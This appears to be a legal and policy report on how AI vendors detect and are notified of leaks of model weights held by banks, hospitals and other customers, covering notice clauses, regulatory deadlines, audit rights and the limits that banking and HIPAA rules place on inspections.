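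HIPAA protects patient information, so it doesn't cover the vendor's original weights. It could cover a version that the hospital fine-tuned on medical records if someone can extract the records from it. The defense rule is wider because it covers harm to a contractor's system as well as to the protected information on it. But it defines a cyber incident as something done through computer networks, so an engineer carrying the weights out on a drive may not fit that definition.

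The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* covers cloud companies, data centers and some other digital businesses. Under the regulation, an incident is significant simply because it could expose the company's trade secrets. But the secrets must be those "of the relevant entity", so a cloud company that hosts somebody else's model could say that the weights are the vendor's secret and not its own.

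Where these laws require one company to warn another, the supplier must warn the customer. A bank's service provider must tell the bank about an incident that materially disrupts its services for four hours or more, or is likely to. HIPAA requires a hospital's suppliers to report breaches of patient information to the hospital. These rules are meant to protect depositors and patients, not a software vendor's property.

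### How much time the vendor can allow

A vendor's own deadline usually starts when the vendor learns of the incident, so a customer that waits a month to report a leak doesn't normally make the vendor late. In New York, for example, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The answer could be different if a contractor runs the installation for the vendor. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *Notifications Requirements* (2024) shows that the US rule for nonbank financial companies treats a company as knowing whatever any employee, officer or other agent knows, unless that person committed the breach. The California and New York laws have no such provision, but a court might still treat a support contractor's knowledge as the vendor's. The two companies would then share one deadline.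 If the vendor needs 48 hours to investigate and write its report, the contractor must notify it within 24 hours to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, or within 72 hours to meet the EU code's 120-hour deadline.

An ordinary customer isn't the vendor's agent, but it has most of the facts. Under the EU code, the first report should give the start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response, as far as the developer knows them. If the customer takes four of the five days to answer questions, the vendor has one day left to report. A contract therefore needs a deadline for the details as well as for the first warning. A vendor that sells in both places would probably use the shortest deadline in all its contracts, so that its staff can follow a single procedure.

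New York may be lenient about facts the vendor can't get. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor said a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified the model. This would help a vendor whose customer has fine-tuned the model. The reporting section of the amended act doesn't repeat this allowance, but it lets a developer amend its report later.

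### An invented example

Suppose a German bank and its New York subsidiary share a model large enough to be covered by the California and New York laws. The vendor has signed the EU code, and its contract has the same notice clause as Mistral's direct terms. An intruder uses a contractor's stolen password to download the weights, and nobody notices for 122 days. That was the median for espionage cases in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which is based on investigations by Google's incident-response business. All times are Frankfurt time.

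| Date in 2027 | What happens | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | The intruder copies the weights | None, because nobody knows |
| Thursday, July 1, 9 a.m. | An engineer sees the stolen account in use; the logs go back only 90 days, to April 2, so they don't show the download | To the vendor, immediately, as a suspected incident |
| Thursday, July 1, 3 p.m. | The bank classifies the intrusion as major under DORA | To the German regulator by 7 p.m. |
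| Monday, July 5, noon | An old backup of the logs shows the download, and the bank tells the vendor | To the EU's AI Office by noon on Saturday, July 10 |
| Monday, August 2, noon | Police tell the vendor that criminals used the stolen model in an attack that injured a hospital patient | To New York by noon on Thursday, August 5, and to California by Tuesday, August 17 |

The subsidiary makes no report under the US bank rule because its services never stopped. The EU code also covers breaches that a developer suspects with reasonable likelihood, so a cautious vendor would count the five days from July 1 and report by July 6.

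Other customers would have different deadlines. A defense contractor that made the same discovery on July 1 would have to report it by 9 a.m. on Sunday, July 4. A hospital would have to notify patients only if the stolen version contained recoverable patient information, and it would have until August 30 to do so.

The notice clause makes a large difference to when the vendor learns of a leak. If it covered only confirmed leaks, the vendor might not hear until July 5. With no clause, it might first hear from the police in August. But even under the strictest clause, the vendor would not hear during the four months before the bank noticed anything.

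### Why the notice may never come

Someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original file or interrupting the model, so the customer won't find anything missing, as it would after a laptop theft. The customer has to detect the copying from a log or unusual network traffic, or learn of it from somebody else.

Mandiant found that the median intrusion it investigated in 2025 had gone unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The 122-day figure for espionage is probably a better guide to how long a government's theft of weights would go unnoticed. Ransomware gangs lower the overall median because they announce themselves to demand money, whereas a spy who has copied a model has good reason to stay hidden. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered.

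The victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of cases. An outside organization told them in 34 percent, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14 percent. A customer may therefore have nothing to report until an outsider tells it about the leak. The vendor can also find out first, particularly if the model appears online, as a Mistral model did in 2024 after a customer's employee leaked it.

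A customer that discovers an intruder may still not know whether the intruder took the weights. In cases involving a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days, but many organizations keep logs for only 90 days. Some intruders also delete the logs. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that routers and similar devices have little storage and can't run the usual security software, so investigators may find few traces on them.

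A vendor could ask customers to keep access logs for longer than a year, which would be cheap compared with the other measures in a license. The logs would also help customers provide the four details Mistral requires, since the time of the incident is often the hardest of these to establish.

The customer also has a reason not to look too closely for leaks. A notice of unauthorized access is a written statement to the vendor's lawyers that the customer has lost something it promised to protect, and it could become the main evidence in a lawsuit.

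act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the European Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Mistral's notice clauses contain no such assurance. A vendor could add one, and could also agree to claim less from a customer that reports within a day. The vendor would give up some money for a better chance of hearing about the leak, which is probably a good trade when the weights are still spreading.

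Concealing a leak is also risky. If the vendor later traces the leak, the customer will have broken the notice clause as well as the confidentiality clause, and a deliberate cover-up could lead to a claim of fraud. These risks matter most to a customer that already knows about the leak, and they give one with only a vague suspicion little reason to investigate.

### Police, lawyers and classified networks

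Police sometimes ask a victim to keep quiet while they watch an intruder. In that case, HIPAA requires a hospital to delay its notices for as long as the police specify in writing, or for up to 30 days after an oral request. Mistral's notice clauses have no such exception, so a customer that complies with an informal request would breach its contract. A customer under a binding secrecy order would have to break either the contract or the order, although a court would almost certainly excuse the breach of contract if the customer obeyed the order.

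The police may also want a copy of the server, including the weights. Mistral AI's partner terms allow disclosures that the law requires, but the customer must give Mistral reasonable notice beforehand, with no exception for an investigation that must stay secret. Adding "to the extent the law permits" to both duties would solve most of the problem.

Reporting duties can also conflict with legal privilege. After a serious breach, a US company often has its outside lawyers hire the investigators, so that privilege keeps the findings out of later lawsuits. Sharing the findings with the vendor, a likely opponent in court, would probably waive that protection. Privilege can fail for other reasons too. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 data breach, partly because Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for the same kind of work.

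Privilege protects communications and lawyers' work, but not the underlying facts. A customer can therefore tell the vendor that somebody downloaded the file on March 1 and still withhold the investigators' report. A sensible clause would require specific facts and log entries. The vendor will usually also want the full report, because it explains how the intruder got in, but the customer's lawyers will usually refuse to share it.

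The 72-hour rule also requires defense contractors to preserve images, meaning complete copies, of the affected systems for at least 90 days and to give them to the Department of Defense if it asks. An image of a model server can include the weights, so investigating a leak may create another copy and place it with the government just when the vendor wants fewer copies. A license for these contractors should expressly allow them to keep and hand over the images, since they have no choice.

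On a classified network, even the fact that an incident happened may be secret. The customer reports it to the government's security officials, who decide what anyone else may know. Emailing the vendor's legal department about it could be a crime. A contract could name a vendor employee with the right clearance to receive the notice, but that employee often couldn't tell colleagues without clearances, including those who would have to change the product or warn other customers.

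## What can a vendor's audit find?

An audit right lets the vendor, or someone it appoints, inspect a customer's records, systems or premises. A good audit can show that a customer is careless with the weights, and sometimes it finds a copy that nobody had listed. It can't prove that no other copy exists. Published audit clauses also seem designed more to find unpaid fees than leaks.

### The published audit rights

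Mistral AI has one audit clause for customers who buy directly and another for those who buy through a reseller. Cohere has an audit clause in its license for reseller clients.

| | Mistral AI, direct | Mistral AI, through a reseller | Cohere, through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 business days | 30 business days | 10 days |
| Auditor | Mistral or a firm it chooses | An outside firm that Mistral chooses and that doesn't compete with the customer | Cohere, the reseller or an independent auditor |
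| Frequency | Once a year | Once a year | No limit |
| Subject | The whole agreement | The license grant, and destruction after the license ends | The client's use of the products |
| Access | Premises and computer systems | Premises and computer systems | "Reasonable assistance" and information |
| Time limit | One year after the term | One year after the term | One year after the term |

Mistral AI's reseller terms limit the audit to Sections 2.1 and 7.5. The duty to protect the weights is in Section 2.5, so checking that protection isn't one of the audit's stated purposes. Mistral could argue that Section 2.1 includes this check anyway, because it grants the license only to customers who comply with all the terms. The customer would answer that Mistral would then have had no reason to name two sections. The customer's reading seems more natural.

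The same clause applies only to purchases through a reseller. A customer that gets its weights through a cloud company and runs them on its own machines does not have to let Mistral audit it under these terms, though the cloud company's contract may require an audit.

Cohere's clause doesn't mention premises, so a client could offer a video call and a folder of records. A forgotten backup is arguably not in "use", although the audit is supposed to check compliance with the whole license, including the duty of confidentiality. Cohere may also build measures into its products to verify or prevent unauthorized use. These could report to Cohere directly from a connected machine, but somebody would have to carry the results out of an air-gapped network.

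Under both of Mistral's clauses, if an audit finds unauthorized use, Mistral can charge the fees the customer should have paid or order the customer to destroy the unauthorized copies. The customer also pays for the audit if it shows a breach. These terms work well against a customer that paid for 500 seats and has 700 users, but they do much less about a contractor who has taken the weights to another company, because no price list covers that and the customer can't destroy a copy it can't reach. Mistral's direct terms preserve its other remedies, though, so it could use the findings in a lawsuit.

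Both of Mistral's clauses also limit it to one audit a year, with no exception for a leak. That is enough for counting seats, but if Mistral inspected a bank in February and heard of a break-in in June, it would already have used its audit for the year. Under the direct terms, it could then rely on the customer's duty to take reasonable steps to limit the damage, which might include letting investigators in.

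Customers' lawyers know about this problem, because they ask for the exception when their clients audit vendors. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026) offers a model contract for companies that buy AI, which lets the customer audit the vendor once a year and again after a security incident. Its commentary describes audit rights as the main way to enforce security promises that are otherwise hard to verify. The same is true of a customer's promises about weights, but the toolkit's license for on-premises models gives the vendor no audit right. One of the co-authors works at Capital One, so a large bank might well open negotiations with a similar draft.

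OpenAI's posted terms for materials on customer systems have no audit clause. Customers may use those materials only with OpenAI's services, so OpenAI can presumably see most of what it needs on its own servers. A private contract for a valuable model on an isolated network probably has an audit clause, and a careful vendor would ask for the right to inspect after an incident.

### What software license audits usually find

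Vendors of ordinary business software often audit their customers. Much of the published data on these audits comes from companies that sell help with them, so it may exaggerate how common and costly they are. Sullivan (2025) surveyed more than 300 readers of a database magazine for *The Rising Cost of Software Compliance*, which a license-management company sponsored. Of those surveyed, 62 percent had been audited by a major vendor within the past year, and 32 percent had paid more than $1 million in extra charges over three years. Flexera, which sells software-tracking tools, reported in 2026 that 48 percent of organizations had been audited in the past year.

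In such an audit, the customer's staff often run the vendor's scripts on their own machines, and the vendor compares the results with its records of what the customer bought. In Sullivan's survey, 83 percent of respondents negotiated the resulting bill down, usually by a quarter or less. Gartner warns that false extrapolation, misread license rules and wrong installation data often inflate the vendor's findings, and it found that vendors' own records are often out of date. A vendor that hasn't recorded how many copies of its model weights it allowed would have similar trouble telling authorized copies from unauthorized ones.

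Sullivan also asked what customers' own advisers had found when they checked for problems. The most common answer was software on machines that had no license for it (27 percent), followed by unlicensed features (22 percent) and too few licenses (20 percent).

Most of the unlicensed use that audits find seems accidental. Redress Compliance, a firm that advises on audits, points out that a single command can switch on a part of an Oracle database that needs a separate license. Flexera likewise blames poor tracking more than intent. Gartner (2024) lists user accounts that never expired as a common problem among customers of the software company SAP. An old account increases the customer's bill in a license audit, and on a registry that stores model weights it could let a former contractor download the model.

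The 27 percent figure is this record's closest parallel to a stray copy of a model. It suggests that a customer can easily lose track of its software and that a search will sometimes find it. But these were installed programs, which leave traces in the operating system and usually run, while weights that an engineer has saved to a portable drive do neither. Sullivan's list of findings has no category for stolen copies.

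### How a custody audit would work

None of the published licenses describes a custody audit, which checks where the weights are and who can copy them. The steps below are an inference from the controls a strict license would require. The example is the modest installation described earlier, with two servers and eleven copies of the model.

The auditor would start by having the customer list every machine, drive and backup that holds the weights, then compare that list with purchase records and the vendor's download log. If the vendor recorded three downloads and the customer lists one, someone has to explain the other two. Many customers will struggle to produce a complete list. In Flexera's survey, only 36 percent of organizations said they had full visibility of their IT systems, and 31 percent said they could see their AI software.

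The auditor then checks the accounts that can read the weights against the list of authorized people and the personnel department's list of people who have left. This quickly reveals shared logins and accounts that stayed open after contractors left. The auditor may also find in the access log that someone read the whole weights file at an odd hour. However, backup software reads the whole file every night, so a theft through the backup account can look routine.

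Records of outbound traffic can show that a copy left over the network, but only for the period they cover. If the customer keeps them for 90 days and the vendor audits once a year, each audit covers only about a quarter of the year.

A long notice period makes this worse. Thirty business days is about 42 calendar days. Unless the customer stops deleting old records when it receives the notice, the oldest 42 of the 90 days of records will be gone by the time the auditor arrives. None of the published audit clauses expressly requires the customer to preserve its logs.

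For backups, the auditor reads the backup system's catalog and restores a few sets to check their contents. This can reveal that the software has been unintentionally copying the weights for months, or that last year's model is still on a tape in an off-site warehouse. The auditor probably won't find a tape that isn't listed in the catalog.

An auditor can use a file-hash search to look for copies of the weights outside the known locations. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a different one. The vendor supplies the hashes of its weight files, and the auditor's program hashes every large file on each machine and checks for matches.

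A program that searches for exact copies of the weight files will find them even if someone has renamed them, but it will miss anything inside an encrypted archive, as well as fine-tuned and compressed versions. A better program would also read the list of layers that many weight files contain, because fine-tuning normally leaves their names and sizes unchanged.

Interviews work best at the end, when the auditor knows enough to ask specific questions. People often talk freely about shortcuts they don't regard as wrong, so an engineer who is asked how the weights reached a second server may mention a portable drive that isn't on any list. An employee who has sold a copy won't mention it, and if the copy left on a drive, the other audit steps may well miss it too.

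### The odds of finding a stray copy

A large customer has more machines than an auditor can examine by hand. If a bank has 2,000 machines that could hold the weights and the auditor inspects 60 of them at random, the chance of finding a single stray copy is 60 divided by 2,000, or 3 percent.

With five copies on separate machines, the auditor has a 97 percent chance of missing each one. The chance of missing all five is about 0.97 to the fifth power, or 86 percent, so the auditor finds at least one about 14 percent of the time. If the only stray copy is off site, the auditor will not find it, no matter how many of the bank's machines they check.

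| What is there to find | 60 machines inspected | 500 inspected | 1,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stray copy | 3% | 25% | 50% |
| Five stray copies on separate machines | 14% | 76% | 97% |
| 200 machines without disk encryption | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| A copy taken off site | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures assume that the auditor recognizes a copy, or a missing control, on any machine inspected. On these figures, an audit is much better at finding weak controls than at finding copies. A bad practice usually affects many machines, so a small sample almost always includes one of them, but a leak needs only a single copy, which a small sample can easily miss.

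A clean result should therefore barely reassure the vendor. A vendor that saw a 10 percent chance of one stray copy among the bank's machines should lower its estimate only to about 9.7 percent after 60 clean inspections.

The auditor can improve these odds by choosing computers according to who has handled the weights instead of at random. If 40 engineers and administrators have handled them, it makes sense to inspect all of their computers first. The customer can also search all 2,000 machines remotely with the software it already uses to manage them. To test that search, the auditor can put a harmless file with a known hash on a few machines and check whether the search finds it. A remote search reaches only machines that are switched on, connected and managed by the customer, so it would miss a copy on a drive in a desk drawer.

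Even a perfect search of every machine the customer owns wouldn't prove that no other copy exists, because copying leaves no mark on the original file and the logs may be incomplete. Mistral's clauses give access to the customer's premises and systems, which don't include an employee's home or a server the employee rents privately. An employee who hears about the audit when the notice arrives has at least ten days to move a copy.

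### Self-reports and assurance reports

Visits are also expensive and disruptive, and secrecy laws or security classifications can bar the vendor from some buildings. A vendor may therefore accept documents instead of a visit.

A vendor's cheapest option is a report from the customer. Mistral's direct terms require customers with a usage limit to send a count of seats, pages or nodes every quarter. The deadline is unclear because the clause gives both January 31 and the fifth day after the quarter ends. Cohere requires a usage report on each instance of its products. Neither vendor's terms require the customer to report how many copies of the weights it holds or where they are.

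A vendor could easily add those questions and ask a senior manager to sign the answers. That would make an honest customer look for its copies, and it would make a false answer a further breach. The answers wouldn't reveal a copy the customer doesn't know about.

An assurance report comes from an outside firm that the customer pays. The best-known kind in the US is SOC 2, which examines an organization's controls for security, confidentiality and related matters. Only licensed accounting firms can issue one (Rubbinaccio, 2026, *Who Audits the Auditors?*). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certification body checks that the organization follows it.

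A customer's SOC 2 report can spare the vendor a lot of work, but the customer normally decides what it covers. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* advises readers to check the report's scope, period and any exceptions. Companies usually commission these reports for the people who buy their services, so a bank's report might cover its payment platform and leave out the servers that run the model. A hospital may not have a report at all.

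The vendor could require a report that covers those servers, but the accountants would still test controls and wouldn't normally search for copies of a file. Bridge and colleagues similarly warn that SOC 2 reports from AI vendors may not cover risks specific to AI, though they think that customers can accept the reports in place of visits for routine compliance.

Some evidence also suggests that accounting firms have issued SOC 2 reports without doing the work properly. In *Delve* (March 2026), the anonymous whistleblower DeepDelver accused the compliance startup Delve of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that simply approved them. The accusations cover both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

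The whistleblower relied on a leaked spreadsheet of draft reports. ComplianceHub.Wiki's summary of the whistleblower's post described more than 490 SOC 2 reports as essentially identical. The law firm Jackson Lewis noted in *The Delve Scandal* (2026) that Delve disputes the accusations. They were still unproven in May, when Chio discussed them in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026).

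Better evidence of a wider problem comes from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, which sets the rules for SOC 2 work. Accounting firms review one another's work under an AICPA program. In May the AICPA alerted these reviewers to SOC 2 work that firms hadn't adapted to the client, where the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests could be identical from one client to the next.

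Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading a single file often won't reveal this, so a suspicious reviewer should compare several, often about five. A vendor that receives reports from many customers could make the same comparison. The article doesn't estimate how many firms do such work. The Journal of Accountancy also reports that the AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, but better criteria won't help if the auditor doesn't test anything.

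A vendor can at least look up the public review record of the firm that signed the SOC 2 report. Rubbinaccio, whose employer sells compliance software, checked the records of 261 such firms. Of these, 193 had published a clean pass, 31 had kept their results private, nine had never had a review and four had failed. The other 24 had passed with deficiencies or had old reviews.

| Method | Who checks | Weak controls | A stray copy on the customer's machines | A copy elsewhere |
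|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own report | The customer | Those it knows about and admits | Only if the customer has already found it | Only if the customer knows and says so |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | A firm the customer pays | Often, if the model's servers are in scope | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| On-site inspection | The vendor or its auditor | Usually | Sometimes | Only through logs or an interview |

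A vendor with many customers would probably do best to combine several kinds of checks. It could ask every customer for a signed list of copies each quarter and a yearly assurance report that names the model's servers. It would then inspect only when a customer's list doesn't match the download records, or in the days after a suspected leak, while the logs still exist. Signed evidence from the hardware about which software is running could also replace some visits. A bank can more easily accept an outside auditor than the vendor's own staff for the remaining inspections, since it doesn't have to show its systems to a supplier.

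## Can a vendor check a bank or a hospital?

A vendor can usually check a bank or hospital only in part, and only if the customer has agreed to it in the contract. Neither the main banking rules nor HIPAA's health privacy rules give a software supplier the right to inspect its customer, and both limit what an outsider may see. Regulators and others already check the security of banks and hospitals, but mostly to protect payments or patient data, so a hospital could pass such a check even if its engineers kept the model weights on their laptops.

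### Banking rules on inspections

Article 30 of the European Union's DORA says that a bank's contract with a technology supplier must give the bank and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" over the supplier if the service supports a critical or important function. This rule would probably cover a license for a model that screens payments for fraud, at least if the vendor also provides updates and support.

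The articles on contracts give the vendor no matching right to inspect the bank. They don't forbid one, so a vendor can ask for it, but the bank's lawyers will start from a template that provides only for inspections of the vendor.

The vendor could still learn something about the bank's security through two of its own duties under Article 30. It must help the bank with incidents related to its service, which may bring in its engineers after a break-in. For critical functions, it must also take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers. If its software is part of the test, the vendor would presumably learn how well that software held up. Mistral's published ban on penetration testing of its products is hard to reconcile with this duty, so a bank that uses a Mistral model for a critical function may need an exception.

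In the US, the three federal agencies that supervise banks (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) cover the same subjects in their *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which sets out principles rather than detailed rules. The guidance describes contracts that let the bank audit the supplier and forbid the supplier to disclose the bank's information. The agencies also expect banks to consider a supplier's access to bank buildings and systems, and whether the supplier's staff have had background checks.

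Under the guidance, a third-party relationship can exist without a contract or any payment. A bank may therefore decide it must vet the vendor's auditor much as it would a new supplier. The vendor would benefit from getting an auditor approved when it signs the license, because if vetting starts after a leak, the bank's logs could be deleted before it finishes.

DORA and the US guidance both allow substitutes for a visit. DORA lets a bank and its supplier agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other clients. Under the US guidance, a bank whose supplier refuses visits can look at other information or add its own controls. Because banks already accept these substitutes from their suppliers, they can't easily call them unreasonable when a vendor proposes using them instead of visiting the bank.

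### What a bank can't show a vendor

The original weights contain no information about the bank's customers, but they are often stored close to files that do. Logs of employees' prompts may include account details. A backup tape that holds the weights may also hold the payments database, and a version of the model that the bank fine-tuned on customer records may reveal some of those records. An auditor who wants to know who copied the model needs only the log of access to the weights files. If the bank keeps that log separate from the prompts, it can show the auditor the log without showing the prompts.

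Supervisory findings are harder to share. Suppose an examiner from the OCC, which supervises national banks, discovers that former contractors can still log in to the registry where the bank keeps the model. The vendor would want to know, but according to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), current rules require the bank to get the agency's approval before disclosing such a finding, with some exceptions. Unauthorized disclosure could apparently lead to criminal penalties.

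The bank can probably still show the vendor its own list of accounts, and a competent auditor would reach the same conclusion from that list. But the bank has to be careful with internal documents that discuss the examiner's findings. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) calls the line between a bank's own work and supervisory information ambiguous and hotly debated.

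In August 2026, the OCC proposed letting banks share findings with service providers without asking it first. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, the OCC argued that its current "one-size-fits-all approach" ignores the context of a disclosure. The provider would have to be a US company with a genuine business need for the information and sign an agreement that subjects it to examination and enforcement by the OCC. Non-US vendors such as Mistral and Cohere would need to contract through US subsidiaries, and few AI vendors would accept a bank regulator's authority just to read about one customer's security weaknesses.

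The proposal also allows sharing only when it is "necessary or appropriate for the efficacy of the supervision process". A vendor's wish to protect its own property doesn't fit that description well.

The FDIC, which supervises many state-chartered banks, has proposed a looser rule. Simpson Thacher explains that the rule would also require a confidentiality agreement, but with less demanding terms. The Federal Reserve eased its limits on sharing with service providers in July 2020, according to Regulatory Report. Two banks with the same weakness could therefore give the same vendor different answers, depending on who supervises them.

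Banks are also reluctant to reveal how their security works, even to regulators. After break-ins at the Treasury and the OCC came to light in December 2024 and February 2025, banks worried that their regulators had become a target. In *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), the US financial trade group SIFMA argues that banks shouldn't share penetration test results, detailed network diagrams or data center locations with anyone outside. An auditor who wanted to visit every machine that holds the weights would need at least the diagrams and the locations.

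Regulators have moved partway toward this position. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), examiners will consider reading highly sensitive documents at the bank or on the bank's own systems, or accepting redacted versions. They can still take a copy if they need one for their records. An AI vendor has no legal power over a bank, so it can hardly expect to take away documents that the bank's own regulator may agree to read on the premises.

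### How Swift makes banks prove their security

Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, runs the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It connects more than 11,000 institutions, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. In 2016, attackers used stolen Swift credentials at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to send fraudulent instructions and took about $81 million.

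Swift responded with a security program for its customers. In the launch announcement (reproduced in FF News' *Customer Security Programme Released by Swift*), Swift stressed that the frauds had occurred on customers' own systems and that nobody had compromised its network. A vendor of model weights has much the same problem, since its own security does not protect the copy in a customer's building.

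Swift publishes a list of controls and updates it every year. The 2025 list had 25 mandatory and 7 advisory controls, though not all apply to every customer, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2025*. Each customer compares its systems with the list and sends Swift a signed declaration by December 31. An independent assessment must support the declaration, according to Swift's *Helping customers strengthen their cyber defences*.

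A bank's internal audit, risk or compliance department can do the independent assessment in place of an outside firm. Swift describes the assessment as cheaper and quicker than a full audit. Banks can accept the program more easily because no outsider has to see their network, but Swift then relies on a bank's employees to report their employer's failings.

Other banks help enforce the program. A bank can share its declaration with the institutions it does business with and ask to see theirs. In an early account of the program, Swift credited this openness with getting more customers to comply.

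Swift describes current compliance rates only as "solid". Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment* gives a much worse impression. Deloitte based the figure on more than 200 assessments it carried out in 2025. It sells these assessments, and its clients may not be typical.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a bank that fails at first can fix the problem before it sends in its declaration. A high failure rate is also compatible with fairly good security. If a bank has a 94 percent chance of meeting each of 25 controls, independently of the others, it will meet all of them only about 21 percent of the time. A bank that misses one control may be quite well protected, although the missing control could be the one needed to stop someone from copying the weights.

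The program's timetable would suit a model license too. In the 2025 version of its list of controls, Swift moved customers with a technical link between their own software and its network into a stricter category. BDO explains that the controls this added were only advisory for that version, so customers couldn't fail for not meeting them. Customers have to show that they comply from the 2026 version on. An AI vendor could also give a year's warning before enforcing a new control, except where a weakness is too dangerous to leave open.

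An AI vendor has much less power over a bank than Swift does. A bank that sends international payments can hardly leave Swift, and the central banks that oversee it discuss its security program in a joint forum, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024). A bank that dislikes an AI vendor's audit terms can license another model or download a free one.

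Vendors might have more success checking customers if they adopted a common list of controls, so that a bank with three licensed models would need only one assessment. They would need antitrust advice first, because they would be competitors agreeing on contract terms.

A bank's Swift declaration is of little use to an AI vendor. It covers the systems that handle payment messages, and a bank would often run a language model on different servers. Even on shared servers, the assessor has no particular reason to ask who has copied the weights. A declaration with many gaps would still be a bad sign, since a bank that can't control access to its payment systems is unlikely to do better with a model.

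Bank regulators' checks on models don't replace an audit by the vendor. The OCC's 2026 guidance on model risk, which replaced its earlier guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI. Even if it covered them, it would do little to address theft, because it concerns the risk of relying on a bad model. An examiner can still inspect the servers as part of a general security review, but the bank may need permission to tell the vendor the result.

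### HIPAA and the inspector

HIPAA has no special rule for a software vendor's inspector, so a hospital may show the inspector identifiable patient information only for a purpose the law permits or with the patient's written authorization. Hospitals usually share data with contractors by treating them as business associates, which are companies that handle patient information on the hospital's behalf. A business associate must sign an agreement to protect the information and becomes directly answerable to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

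An assessor whom the vendor sends to protect its property doesn't fit this category well, because the assessor works for the vendor. The hospital could argue that checking its own compliance with a license is part of running a hospital, but a cautious privacy officer might not want to rely on that argument. It would be safer for the hospital to hire the assessor, with the vendor approving the choice. The assessor would then act for the hospital and could sign the usual agreement. The hospital would still have to limit the assessor's access to the minimum information necessary for the job.

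Keeping patient information out of the inspection is better still. If the hospital takes reasonable precautions, HIPAA doesn't require an agreement with a cleaner who might glimpse a name on a screen, and it probably doesn't require one with an inspector who reads only a list of accounts and a log of access to the weights.

A search of the hospital's disks could disclose patients' names even if the program only calculates hashes, because the program would list every large file, and the names of scans and letters often include the patient's name. The hospital's staff could run the program and show the inspector only the files that match the vendor's hashes, but the inspector would first want to test the program with a planted file.

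The vendor also shouldn't take away a copy of a model that the hospital has fine-tuned on medical records. The inspector can compare its layers with the original's on the hospital's own machine.

### What the HIPAA audits found

The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017, according to HHS. Covered entities include hospitals, other providers and insurers. These were mostly desk audits, in which the office reviewed documents without visiting. It found that most of the organizations had not properly analyzed or managed the risks to their patient data.

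The department's inspector general later reviewed the audit program and criticized it. Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024) reported that the audits had covered only 8 of the 180 requirements in the office's own audit protocol. According to TechTarget, only two of the eight came from HIPAA's security rule, and both were administrative. The auditors tested no physical or technical safeguards, so a hospital could complete an audit without being asked whether it encrypted its disks or locked its server room.

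The follow-up was weak too. The inspector general counted 70 organizations with serious compliance issues, and the Office for Civil Rights completed further reviews of three, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OCR missed opportunities to prevent health information breaches*. Healthcare Dive reported that the office didn't require the organizations it audited to correct the problems. The office carried out no audits between 2017 and the inspector general's report in November 2024.

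The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* concluded that the Office for Civil Rights (OCR)'s oversight of the program had not been effective at improving cybersecurity. It recommended, among other things, that OCR start testing physical and technical safeguards. OCR agreed with three of the recommendations and rejected one. It also said it would resume audits, according to Foley & Lardner's *OCR Says HIPAA Audits Will Resume*.

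Most enforcement follows a complaint or a breach. By October 2024, the office had reported 152 settlements and penalties since 2003, worth about $145 million in total, or an average of just under $1 million each. In February 2024, attackers broke into Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, through a remote-access portal that required only a password. They took data on about 190 million people in the largest US health data breach reported up to then.

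A vendor can learn something from these figures about the general state of security in health care, but not much about a particular hospital with a clean record. The hospital may never have had an audit, and if it did, the auditors probably didn't look at its servers. The breach figures count patients whose information was exposed, so a hospital could lose the vendor's whole model without adding to the count.

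A bad record is more useful. If intruders reached a hospital's patient files through an old contractor account, they might have reached the model the same way had the hospital held it then. A vendor could reasonably ask what the hospital has changed since and make delivery of the weights depend on the answer.

### Workable compromises

Banks and their regulators already have several ways to inspect sensitive material without requiring its holder to hand it over. A vendor could adopt most of them, although no published model license provides for them in detail.

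| Compromise | Who uses it or may use it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| An independent assessor reports to the other side | Swift's customers; very small EU financial firms, which may delegate their inspection of suppliers under DORA | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| The inspector watches a screen or reads documents on the customer's premises | US banks with their regulators | Systems that the customer doesn't open |
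| The customer provides redacted or summarized records | US banks with their regulators | Whatever the customer removes, by mistake or on purpose |
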